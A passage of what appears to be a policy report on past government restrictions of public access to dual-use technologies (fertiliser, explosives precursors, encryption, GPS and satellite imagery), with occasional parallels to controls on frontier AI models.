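Even so, the law would have ended public access in the strict sense. The Department of Homeland Security's proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), would require buyers and sellers to register with the department, which would check their names against a terrorist database and normally answer within 72 hours. Sellers would verify each buyer's identity and keep records for two years. The department had consulted the public in 2008 and received 33 responses, 20 of them from companies and trade associations. Many respondents expected the fertiliser to become more expensive,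 and they disagreed about whether farmers could switch to something else.

Comments on the proposal closed in December 2011, and the department never issued a final rule. Farm opposition does not fully explain this, because by 2015 the fertiliser industry was asking for the rule. The Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015) reports that the industry preferred one national standard to differing state laws. Mining companies wanted an exemption, arguing that ATF already regulated them. Bennie Thompson, the congressman who had written the original bill, wanted the department to revise its proposal because the market had changed. The department said it was trying to balance public safety against the cost to business.

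In its spring 2015 regulatory agenda, the Department of Homeland Security (2015) listed the rule as at the final stage. The department's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) lists it as a long-term action, and the *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* page from CISA, the agency now responsible, still calls it a proposal.

Timing probably mattered as much as lobbying. In 1970 Congress wrote the licence requirement into the Act itself while the bombings were still in the news. The fertiliser law came twelve years after the attack that prompted it and relied on officials to work out a detailed scheme. Most of the public pressure had gone by then, and people could still buy fertiliser without anyone having had to win an argument for keeping it available.

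### The European Union's rules on precursors

The European Union went further and restricted explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. Its first regulation, adopted in 2013 and applied from September 2014, limited sales to the general public, while professionals could still buy the chemicals. Some AI developers have since adopted this form of tiered access for their strongest models. Member states could still license private buyers to obtain restricted chemicals. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/98* describes a lighter option for three of the chemicals, under which the seller recorded each sale in a register.

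The European Commission reviewed these rules in 2017. According to EuCheMS, an association of European chemical societies, the review concluded that the rules had helped to reduce access to dangerous precursors, but that people planning terrorist attacks were still obtaining them. The review relied on discussions with governments and industry, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017). Such discussions can show whether shops follow the rules, but not how many attacks the rules prevented.

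The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the first regulation. Its preamble states that national rules had diverged and that the earlier restrictions had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" precursors. The new rules, which have applied to buyers and sellers since February 2021, aim to make the limits on the public more uniform and to ensure that businesses throughout the supply chain report suspicious transactions.

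In a later report, the European Commission calls the 2019 regulation a key instrument against terrorism and names five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives. All five attacks, two in Britain, two in France and one in Belgium, took place after the first regulation applied and before the second did. They show that restricting the public had not been enough to stop determined attackers, but they don't test the present rules. Parltrack's *2010/0246(COD) Marketing and use of explosives precursors* records that the 2017 review had also raised the possibility of extending the regulation to professional users. That would have placed burdens on businesses that the rules had so far left largely alone and relied on to spot suspicious buyers.

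## Strong encryption, from munition to mass product

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, American export rules treated it as a munition. Today it protects online payments and private messages, usually without the user noticing, and almost anyone can use it without asking permission.

Governments find encryption software much harder to control than dynamite. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, wrote in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that a disk of encryption software looks the same as any other disk. Once a single copy reaches a foreign country, people can make an unlimited number of copies from it.

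### Keys and key length

A well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key, a very large number, has to be secret. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Anyone who intercepts a message and knows of no flaw in the cipher has to try keys until one works.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this to a message with a 40-bit key. The student's $83,000 graphics computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days. The same machine would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key, and vastly longer for the other lengths that came up in the disputes of the 1990s:

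| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 13 trillion trillion years |

A million machines, each a million times faster than the student's, would still need 13 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, nearly a thousand times the age of the universe. A 56-bit key can be found this way, because many processors can share the work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

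### Public research and the export rules

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s, it had little competition from American academics. Then the government asked for designs for a public cipher to protect unclassified information. It adopted one from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key. Researchers everywhere could study it.

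In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to correspond in secret had to exchange a key beforehand, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a secret over a line that others were tapping. The following year three MIT researchers devised RSA, a system in which each person has a public key and a matching private key that they keep to themselves. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. Online shopping came to depend on such methods, since a customer and a shop have usually never met.

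The NSA still knew things that academics did not, including a powerful code-breaking technique they did not rediscover until the late 1980s. IBM had also found the technique and kept it secret at the agency's request. But the agency had lost its near-monopoly, because anyone could now learn to build a strong cipher from journals and textbooks.

No American law restricted encryption at home, but a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The department had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review its decisions. According to the National Research Council, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption to people whose messages it hoped to read, and it wanted companies to bring it the details of new products. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) explains that "export" came to include releasing encryption technology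 to a foreigner inside the United States, much as the 2026 licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 covered foreigners living there.

Over time the government relaxed the rules for users it trusted. Banks could obtain encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their own foreign offices. The public did not benefit from the banks' influence, because the banks had their own exemption. For mass-market software, a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association allowed easy export if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analysis behind that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

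Americans ended up with weakened products too, because software companies made about half their sales abroad and selling and supporting two versions of each product was expensive. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version with 128-bit keys in North America. It limited the free internet version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it, and most Americans used that version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not.

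In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, showed how little protection this gave by recovering the name and address in a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. The work took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Doligez noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

Some people made strong encryption available before the rules changed. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people with ordinary computers encrypt their email using public keys. It appeared on the internet in June 1991 and soon reached other countries. After a complaint from RSA Data Security, the company that licensed the RSA method, the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence.

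The government closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies already distributed, just as a conviction today could not recall published AI model weights. PGP still reached only a small part of the public, because users had to find it, install it and manage their own keys. The National Research Council observed that businesses were unlikely to rely on software without a reputable company behind it, and that such programs therefore threatened intelligence gathering less than encryption inside popular products would.

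In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a middle option, the Clipper chip. This telephone microchip used an 80-bit cipher, far stronger than anything companies could freely export. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. Police or intelligence officers with legal authority could ask for both halves and listen to the calls. Buying the chip was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it a standard.

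Hardly anyone bought Clipper. The cipher was secret, so independent experts could not check it properly, and many suspected that the NSA had weakened it. The secrecy also confined it to hardware, because anyone could take apart a software version and read the method. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the American government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the part that gave the police access. Clipper was a finished proposal with the government's full support, but the compromise was voluntary, and it offered customers nothing they could not get elsewhere without the escrow.

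### The government's case and the 1996 report

The officials who defended the controls had serious arguments. American intelligence agencies learned a great deal from intercepted foreign messages, many of them unencrypted. Police with a court order could tap the telephones of organised criminals. Strong encryption built into ordinary products would protect terrorists planning a bombing as well as it protected a company's trade secrets, and police could not unlock it even with a court order.

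The National Research Council accepted that these interests were legitimate. Thirteen of the 16 members of its committee had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without seeing secret material. This weakened a common defence of the controls, that outsiders did not know enough to judge them.

The committee also found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found none that did. But major powers designed their own ciphers, and few people in America used encryption either, though no law stopped them. The committee thought the low use of encryption abroad was probably due to both the controls and a lack of interest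 in security.

The committee recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government should relax export controls but not end them. Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export if their makers gave the government full technical details. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. The committee expected relaxation mainly to help the American technology industry keep its lead over foreign competitors and to give American companies operating abroad better protection for their information. It also argued that encryption could help protect banks, power grids and air traffic control, as well as companies that foreign spies were targeting. Wide use would therefore help the police and the armed forces in some ways while hindering them in others.

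The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but within about two years the Electronic Frontier Foundation used its machine to show that this was too optimistic.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In late 1996 President Clinton transferred commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports that have both civilian and military uses. The transfer was a smaller concession than it appeared. The Commerce Department normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere, and courts could review its decisions. Clinton's order dropped that requirement for encryption and barred courts from reviewing whether equivalents were available abroad.

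The new rules were also an attempt to revive key escrow, now called key recovery. Companies could export products of any strength if the authorities had a way to obtain the keys. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop and sell products with it. This exemption was due to last two years.

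Exported browsers contained 128-bit encryption but used it only on sites with a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions could obtain. In 1999 the government extended the certificates to online merchants, insurers and healthcare organisations. Tiered access worked technically because browsers could recognise the certificates automatically. But as more kinds of business qualified, weaker protection for everyone else became harder to justify.

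### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it online. Under the State Department's rules, he first had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. With support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, he sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected source code, the text in which programmers write software, as speech. The government answered that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed.

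Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in April 1996 that source code was speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they required writers to get an official's permission before publishing. But on 30 September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the ruling. New export rules took effect before the rehearing could take place, so the appeals court never issued a final ruling on the question.

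### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, and they tried to prove it by counting products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar count 18 months earlier. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers presented their findings to Congress in June 1999. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later described the work as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules.

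The researchers compiled the count quickly, mostly from websites and appeals on mailing lists, and part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. They did not measure how many people used the products they listed. When the National Research Council examined brochures for a small number of the foreign products in an earlier version of the survey, it found serious flaws, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. But the council had no reason to think that American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality.

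The ciphers inside these products were some of the best evidence that the controls were failing. At least 36 of the products used Blowfish, a cipher that the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier had designed and published. Foreign companies could not easily buy strong American software, but they could read about American methods and write their own.

Hoffman and colleagues also quote a government advisory committee on the German company Brokat, which entered the internet banking market because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than Netscape or Microsoft were allowed to export. By 1998 Brokat had half the European market, but encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue. The export controls had therefore helped a foreign rival win much more business than the encryption alone was worth.

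Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found that 546 of 865 products were foreign. They write that the earlier survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. That claim is too strong, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Both surveys do show that a determined buyer had plenty of choice.

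### The rules of January 2000

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers. The rules took effect on 14 January 2000. They also let programmers publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Browser makers stopped producing a weaker export version, and strong encryption became a standard part of software that ordinary people already used.

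The government kept much of its control over encryption exports. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), which describes the Commerce Department's policy, officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports after export, and kept a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreign consumers, but it still tried to keep it from the buyers that most interested its intelligence agencies. The reviews also preserved one of the original purposes of the controls, because companies still had to describe their products to the government.

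### Why the controls ended

People began copying encryption software early, but the controls lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared. Copying did make a harsher policy impractical. The National Research Council thought a ban on encryption without key escrow would be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt their data before passing it through an approved device, and officials might struggle to prove that a file was encrypted. But most people never looked for PGP. They got strong encryption when large companies, which obeyed the law, could legally build it into a browser.

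Foreign substitutes alone don't explain the timing either, since hundreds already existed when the government imposed its key-recovery conditions in 1996. They mattered more once they began to take business from American companies. The Brokat case was a better argument than a list of 805 products because it showed a specific industry moving to a foreign supplier.

Commercial lobbying best explains when the controls ended and which ones survived. A small number of rich companies stood to lose foreign sales, and many members of Congress supported their clear demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that in 1999 five House committees reported on one bill to loosen the rules and a Senate committee approved another. Neither became law, but they gave the administration a reason to act before Congress did. The rules of January 2000 gave the companies what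 they wanted most, a worldwide market for retail products, and kept the restrictions on sales to foreign governments, which mattered to fewer companies.

The Bernstein ruling came four months before the announcement and must have added to the pressure. But it concerned the publication of source code, and would not necessarily have allowed Microsoft to export Windows with strong encryption. The courts probably influenced the lenient treatment of published code most clearly.

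The security argument for strong encryption dated back to at least 1996, but the government had accepted only part of it. It became more persuasive as shopping and banking moved online and demonstrations of key-breaking became cheaper. Officials could also use it to support liberalisation without abandoning national security as a goal, which a purely commercial argument would not have allowed. Its proponents were right to warn about deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use keys of the old export strength, because nobody had removed the code for them.

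No single attack drew public attention to encryption in the 1990s as the bombings of 1969 and 1970 had to dynamite. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came soon after the liberalisation, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law guaranteeing the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then encryption was part of ordinary commerce, and such a law would have forced many businesses to replace products they relied on. Congress did tighten the rules on buying explosives in 2002.

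### Apple's withdrawal in the United Kingdom

A company that provides encryption as part of an online service can still take it away. Apple encrypts everything that customers store on iCloud, its online storage service, but by default it keeps the keys and can give readable data to the police when they have a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for backups, photos and most other data only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

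In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British Home Secretary had given Apple a secret order, known as a technical capability notice, demanding the ability to reach such data worldwide. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, explain that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption the company has applied, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

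That same month Apple withdrew the setting from British users. The notice is still secret, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting. Apple has said that it has never built a way around its own encryption and never will. The withdrawal allowed it to keep that promise while leaving most British customers' data obtainable by warrant.

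The government's public argument closely resembles the American one of the 1990s. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to do so. The government argues that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than technology companies.

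Schneier and colleagues had argued in 2016 that rules like this mainly affect innocent people, because serious criminals can easily switch to foreign products. British users can encrypt their files with other software before uploading them, though few are likely to do so. But in 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services when they learned that the authorities had access. If they are right, weakening a popular product could help the police even though better-protected ones exist.

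Americans had a powerful government to defend them. The tribunal judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) sets out what followed. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the dispute had annoyed the American vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But the Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), observers believe the new order applies only to the United Kingdom.

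British users have had to rely on the courts. Apple challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple filed another in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals have a separate case.

For almost two years the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this position and confirmed that Apple had received one. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Keenan and Basri believe that no British court had previously confirmed such an order publicly against the government's wishes.

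The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Carmichael and colleagues report that both sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple wants the tribunal to decide, among other things, whether the government can use these powers to control the security features a company offers its customers. New British users cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users still have it, but Apple says they will eventually have to turn it off themselves or lose the use of their accounts.

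## Satellite navigation and satellite images

Apple could take a feature away from British customers because it ran the service they used. Satellite operators have the same power over people who depend on their signals or pictures. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets anyone with a receiver find their location. Companies with imaging satellites sell pictures of the ground to traders, insurers, journalists and governments.

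The United States has restricted public access to both satellite navigation and satellite images. It stopped deliberately degrading the public GPS signal in 2000 and later ordered satellites that lack the ability to degrade it. Its legal powers over commercial satellite images have also narrowed, but American companies still withheld images of a whole region for months in 2026.

### How the United States degraded GPS

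Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock, the receiver could work out its position from three such distances. Its clock is cheap, so it uses a fourth satellite to work out how wrong the clock is. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the receiver misjudges the distance by about 30 metres.

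GPS satellites sent an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes the encrypted signal as the Precise Positioning Service, for users with authorised decryption equipment. The designers had expected the open signal to be much less accurate, but tests showed that it was far more accurate than they had planned. In 1990 the Defense Department began deliberately adding errors to the open signal, a feature called Selective Availability.

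Spirent's *Selective availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post from a maker of test equipment, explains that the satellites added noise to their clock signals. This increased an ordinary receiver's error from about 20 metres to as much as 100, but military receivers could remove the noise. A sailor with a 100-metre error could still cross an ocean but could not safely follow a narrow channel in fog.

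Civilian engineers worked around the error with a method called differential GPS. They set up a station with a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. If one satellite appeared 40 metres too far away, the station broadcast a correction of minus 40 metres for that satellite, and nearby receivers applied it. This worked because the false clock signal affected every receiver in the area almost equally. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, spending public money to correct an error that another part of the government was adding.

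Users needed extra equipment to receive the corrections and had to be within a few hundred kilometres of a station. Most hikers and drivers went without the corrections, but a hostile army could have afforded its own stations. Selective Availability therefore mainly hindered people who posed no threat.

The deliberate error in civilian GPS signals also hindered American soldiers. When the United States sent troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990, it had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones. According to Spirent, the government switched the error off from August 1990 to July 1991.

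### The promise of 1983 and the switch-off of 2000

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. About two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS once it was operational. The designers of GPS had already included an open signal, although people often date public access to this announcement. The announcement added a presidential commitment that airlines and manufacturers could plan around, but the government still degraded the signal seven years later.

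In March 1996 President Clinton set a policy of encouraging civilian and commercial use of GPS worldwide, and promised to end Selective Availability within ten years. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that Selective Availability would end that night, 1 May, and that civilians would then find their position up to ten times more accurately.

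An official page, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, predicted more cautiously that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. The error first measured was much smaller, at 2.8 metres horizontally during the first few hours, according to *Data From the First Week*. That figure came from one receiver over a short period, so it indicates what the signal made possible rather than what a driver between tall buildings could expect.

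The change reached every satellite at once, and existing receivers needed no modification. The government could have switched the error back on just as easily. It said it never intended to, but users had only that statement to rely on until 18 September 2007. That day the government announced that the next generation of satellites would not have the feature that produces the error, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. Adding the feature again would mean designing and launching new satellites, which would take much longer than the day a president needs to reverse a policy.

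According to the government's page on *Selective Availability*, the military was developing ways to deny GPS in a particular region instead of degrading it everywhere. This would protect its forces while letting civilians elsewhere keep the accurate signal. Civil aviation had been pressing for a better signal since about 1991, so pressure from users alone does not explain the decision to remove the deliberate error. By 2000, differential GPS had also made the error easy to avoid, and the government had a growing commercial reason to drop it.

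### Why Europe built Galileo anyway

European transport ministers approved funding to develop Galileo, a rival to GPS, in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal, so poor accuracy can't have been the main reason. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that it was enough that the United States could still cut off the service in a crisis. They add that Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou, and that the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. In their view, even close allies cannot fully rely on American assurances, and they see a close parallel with frontier AI.

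Galileo's supporters also expected European companies to profit from new equipment and services, and wanted a system under civilian control. Russia's system, GLONASS, dates from the Soviet period, and Russia would probably have wanted its own system whatever the United States promised. Fear of American control therefore explains Galileo better than it explains GLONASS, and even for Galileo it is hard to separate from the hope of building an industry.

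Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Smartphones now combine signals from several systems, so most would keep working if GPS failed. This protects the public better than an American promise could, though a local jammer can block several systems at once because they use similar frequencies.

### Licences for commercial images

Until the 1990s the sharpest satellite images came from spy satellites, and governments kept them secret. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 set up the present system for licensing private American imaging satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. In 1994 the Clinton administration encouraged companies to apply, partly because French and Russian sellers were already in the market.

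Until 2014, the US government barred American companies from selling ordinary customers satellite images in which each pixel covered a width of ground smaller than 50 centimetres. It then lowered the limit to 25 centimetres, allowing more detailed images.

Licences could also include a condition called shutter control, which let the government order a company to stop collecting or distributing images of an area for national security reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) points out that such an order goes to a satellite company rather than a news publisher, which makes it hard to challenge under the First Amendment. The government has never formally used this power.

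Rules that took effect in July 2020 made the conditions depend on what customers can already buy elsewhere. When a company applies for a licence, officials compare its planned images with those on the market:

| Who already offers substantially the same images | What the American licence allows the government to do |
|---|---|
| Foreign sellers | Impose basic conditions, without shutter control |
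| Only other American companies | Order temporary limits on collection or sale |
| Nobody | Order temporary limits and add further conditions, normally for no more than three years |

Suppose an American company wants to sell ordinary satellite photographs with 50-centimetre pixels. The European company Airbus has sold images that sharp for more than a decade, so shutter control would reduce the American company's sales without hiding anything. The company therefore gets the lightest conditions. If it planned to sell radar images much sharper than anyone else's, it would start with the strictest conditions.

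The same principle had already changed the rules for images of Israel. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of the country more detailed than those available commercially elsewhere. NOAA set the limit at 2 metres and kept it there for years after Airbus, a foreign competitor, had made it pointless by selling images with 50-centimetre pixels. British archaeologists who studied the region pointed out the discrepancy, and in 2020 NOAA lowered the limit to 40 centimetres. This increased the number of pixels covering a car from about two to about 50.

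The 2020 rules also commit the government to restricting the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", as the Columbia Journalism Review quotes them. But they limit only what the government can order, and do not prevent it from buying the images or asking companies to withhold them.

### Exclusive images of Afghanistan

The government had already shown in 2001 that it could restrict access to satellite images without an order. When the war in Afghanistan began that October, Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. The Pentagon bought all of the satellite's time over Afghanistan, reportedly for about $1.9 million a month. For roughly two months, nobody else could buy new Ikonos images of the war.

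An order would have cost the company sales, and news organisations could have challenged it in court. The purchase paid the company, so the company had no reason to object. The purchase was also cheap because only one company was selling. By 2026 many more satellites were operating, including foreign ones whose images the Pentagon could not expect to buy up.

### Ukraine's loss of access in 2025

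In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. The US government also suspended Ukraine's accounts on an American platform that provided unclassified commercial satellite images, many of them from Maxar, an American company now called Vantor. It restored the accounts within days, after Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire proposal.

The United States had bought the images and was sharing them with another government, so cutting Ukraine off was not strictly a withdrawal of public access. Ukraine could still buy images from companies under its own contracts. But the US government could block Ukraine's accounts immediately without using shutter control, because they were part of an American programme. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Vantor and similar companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted satellite services under their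 own control.

Ukraine had itself asked for restrictions. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared Russia would use them.

### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. Within days, news organisations were using commercial satellite images to report damage that the Pentagon had not yet described. They also showed that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people. Many of the pictures came from Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land every day.

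On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by 96 hours. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) notes that customers could usually get new images within a few hours. Days later Planet extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians.

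On 4 April Planet indefinitely stopped ordinary distribution of images of the region taken since 9 March (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It told customers that the US government had asked all image providers to withhold such images voluntarily. Planet would instead release them case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Public access to new images of the war had therefore ended, although some people could still get them by justifying each request.

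Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. It was already applying its own limits on sales in areas where American and allied forces were operating, including parts of the Middle East. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor said in March it would not delay images for journalists in its news programme, though it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reports that Satellogic, another imaging company, also limited commercial sales of images of Iran.

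#### Whether the restrictions protected troops

The military argument is most convincing for recent images of things that move. An enemy could use a new image to target a parked aircraft or a ship, but it would be much less useful two weeks later. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and that an indefinite hold might not add anything. He suspected that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits concern for troops under attack. No document has shown which motive was stronger, and several American agencies declined to comment or did not reply.

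Iran may not have needed American satellite images. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used them, and several news outlets reported that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. The restriction therefore probably hindered journalists more than it hindered Iran's armed forces, although Iran might still have valued a daily supply of Planet's images.

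Journalists found substitutes. Some bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, while others used free but less detailed ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Iran had published images of its strikes on American bases, and Washington Post reporters checked these against older Planet images and recent Copernicus ones. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed, far more than officials had acknowledged.

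These methods were slower and missed things that Planet's daily images would have caught. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public information, said that independent checking matters most in the first one to three days after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Another company's images may be just as sharp but arrive too late, or there may be none from that day. A foreign seller can therefore pass a test based on sharpness without replacing the daily images that Planet's customers lost.

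#### A European delay at American request

The United States also asked the European Union on 26 May for a 24-hour delay in publishing data from the Copernicus satellites Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, according to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The Council agreed on 13 July. The coordinates it published enclose about 100,000 square kilometres in and near the Gulf of Oman, roughly the area of Iceland.

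The measure was much narrower than Planet's. Almost all of the area is sea, and ships move a long way in a day, so a short delay suits the aim of preventing attacks on them. The delay would do little to conceal damage on land. But the decision sets no end date, and the European Commission has said the delay will last as long as necessary, according to Geoawesome.

In April, The National (2026) had predicted that satellites from more countries would make images harder for any one power to control. The European decision gives reason to doubt that this will happen quickly. A foreign source gives users an alternative only if its own government lets it refuse American requests, and Europe's free service agreed to one within seven weeks. Chinese companies had no similar reason to cooperate.

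#### The return of the restrictions

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that by early July Planet had restored access to its Middle East images, including those from the months it had withheld. Historians and investigators could then study what had happened during that period. But the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, and by the end of November Planet was again limiting images of the region at the government's request. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that the limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the images to assess harm to civilians.

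### The government as operator and as customer

The American government wanted people around the world to adopt GPS. It charged nothing for the signal and gained when American companies sold receivers or airlines flew more safely. Degrading the signal therefore worked against the government's aims, and more so with every new user. The government could not easily degrade the signal only for foreigners, since everyone received the same broadcast.

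The government is the most important customer for satellite images. Defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than half in 2025. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion video (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), argues that any pressure from the government carries great weight with satellite image companies because it buys more from them than anyone else. A newspaper that loses access to images can complain or go to Airbus, but it cannot replace the revenue that comes from the government.

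This probably helps explain why a request was enough in 2026. A voluntary arrangement also leaves customers without an order to challenge in court. But the companies may have agreed for other reasons. Planet began delaying images before the April request, and both Planet and Maxar had restricted images of Gaza in 2023. Their managers may have feared that someone would use the images to kill people.

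Images are also easier to restrict than GPS was. A company can withhold pictures of one region and keep selling the rest without most of its customers noticing. Governments also have more reason to restrict images, because pictures can reveal embarrassing things they have done and a navigation signal cannot. Because of these differences, comparing images with GPS cannot show how much the government's purchases mattered on their own.

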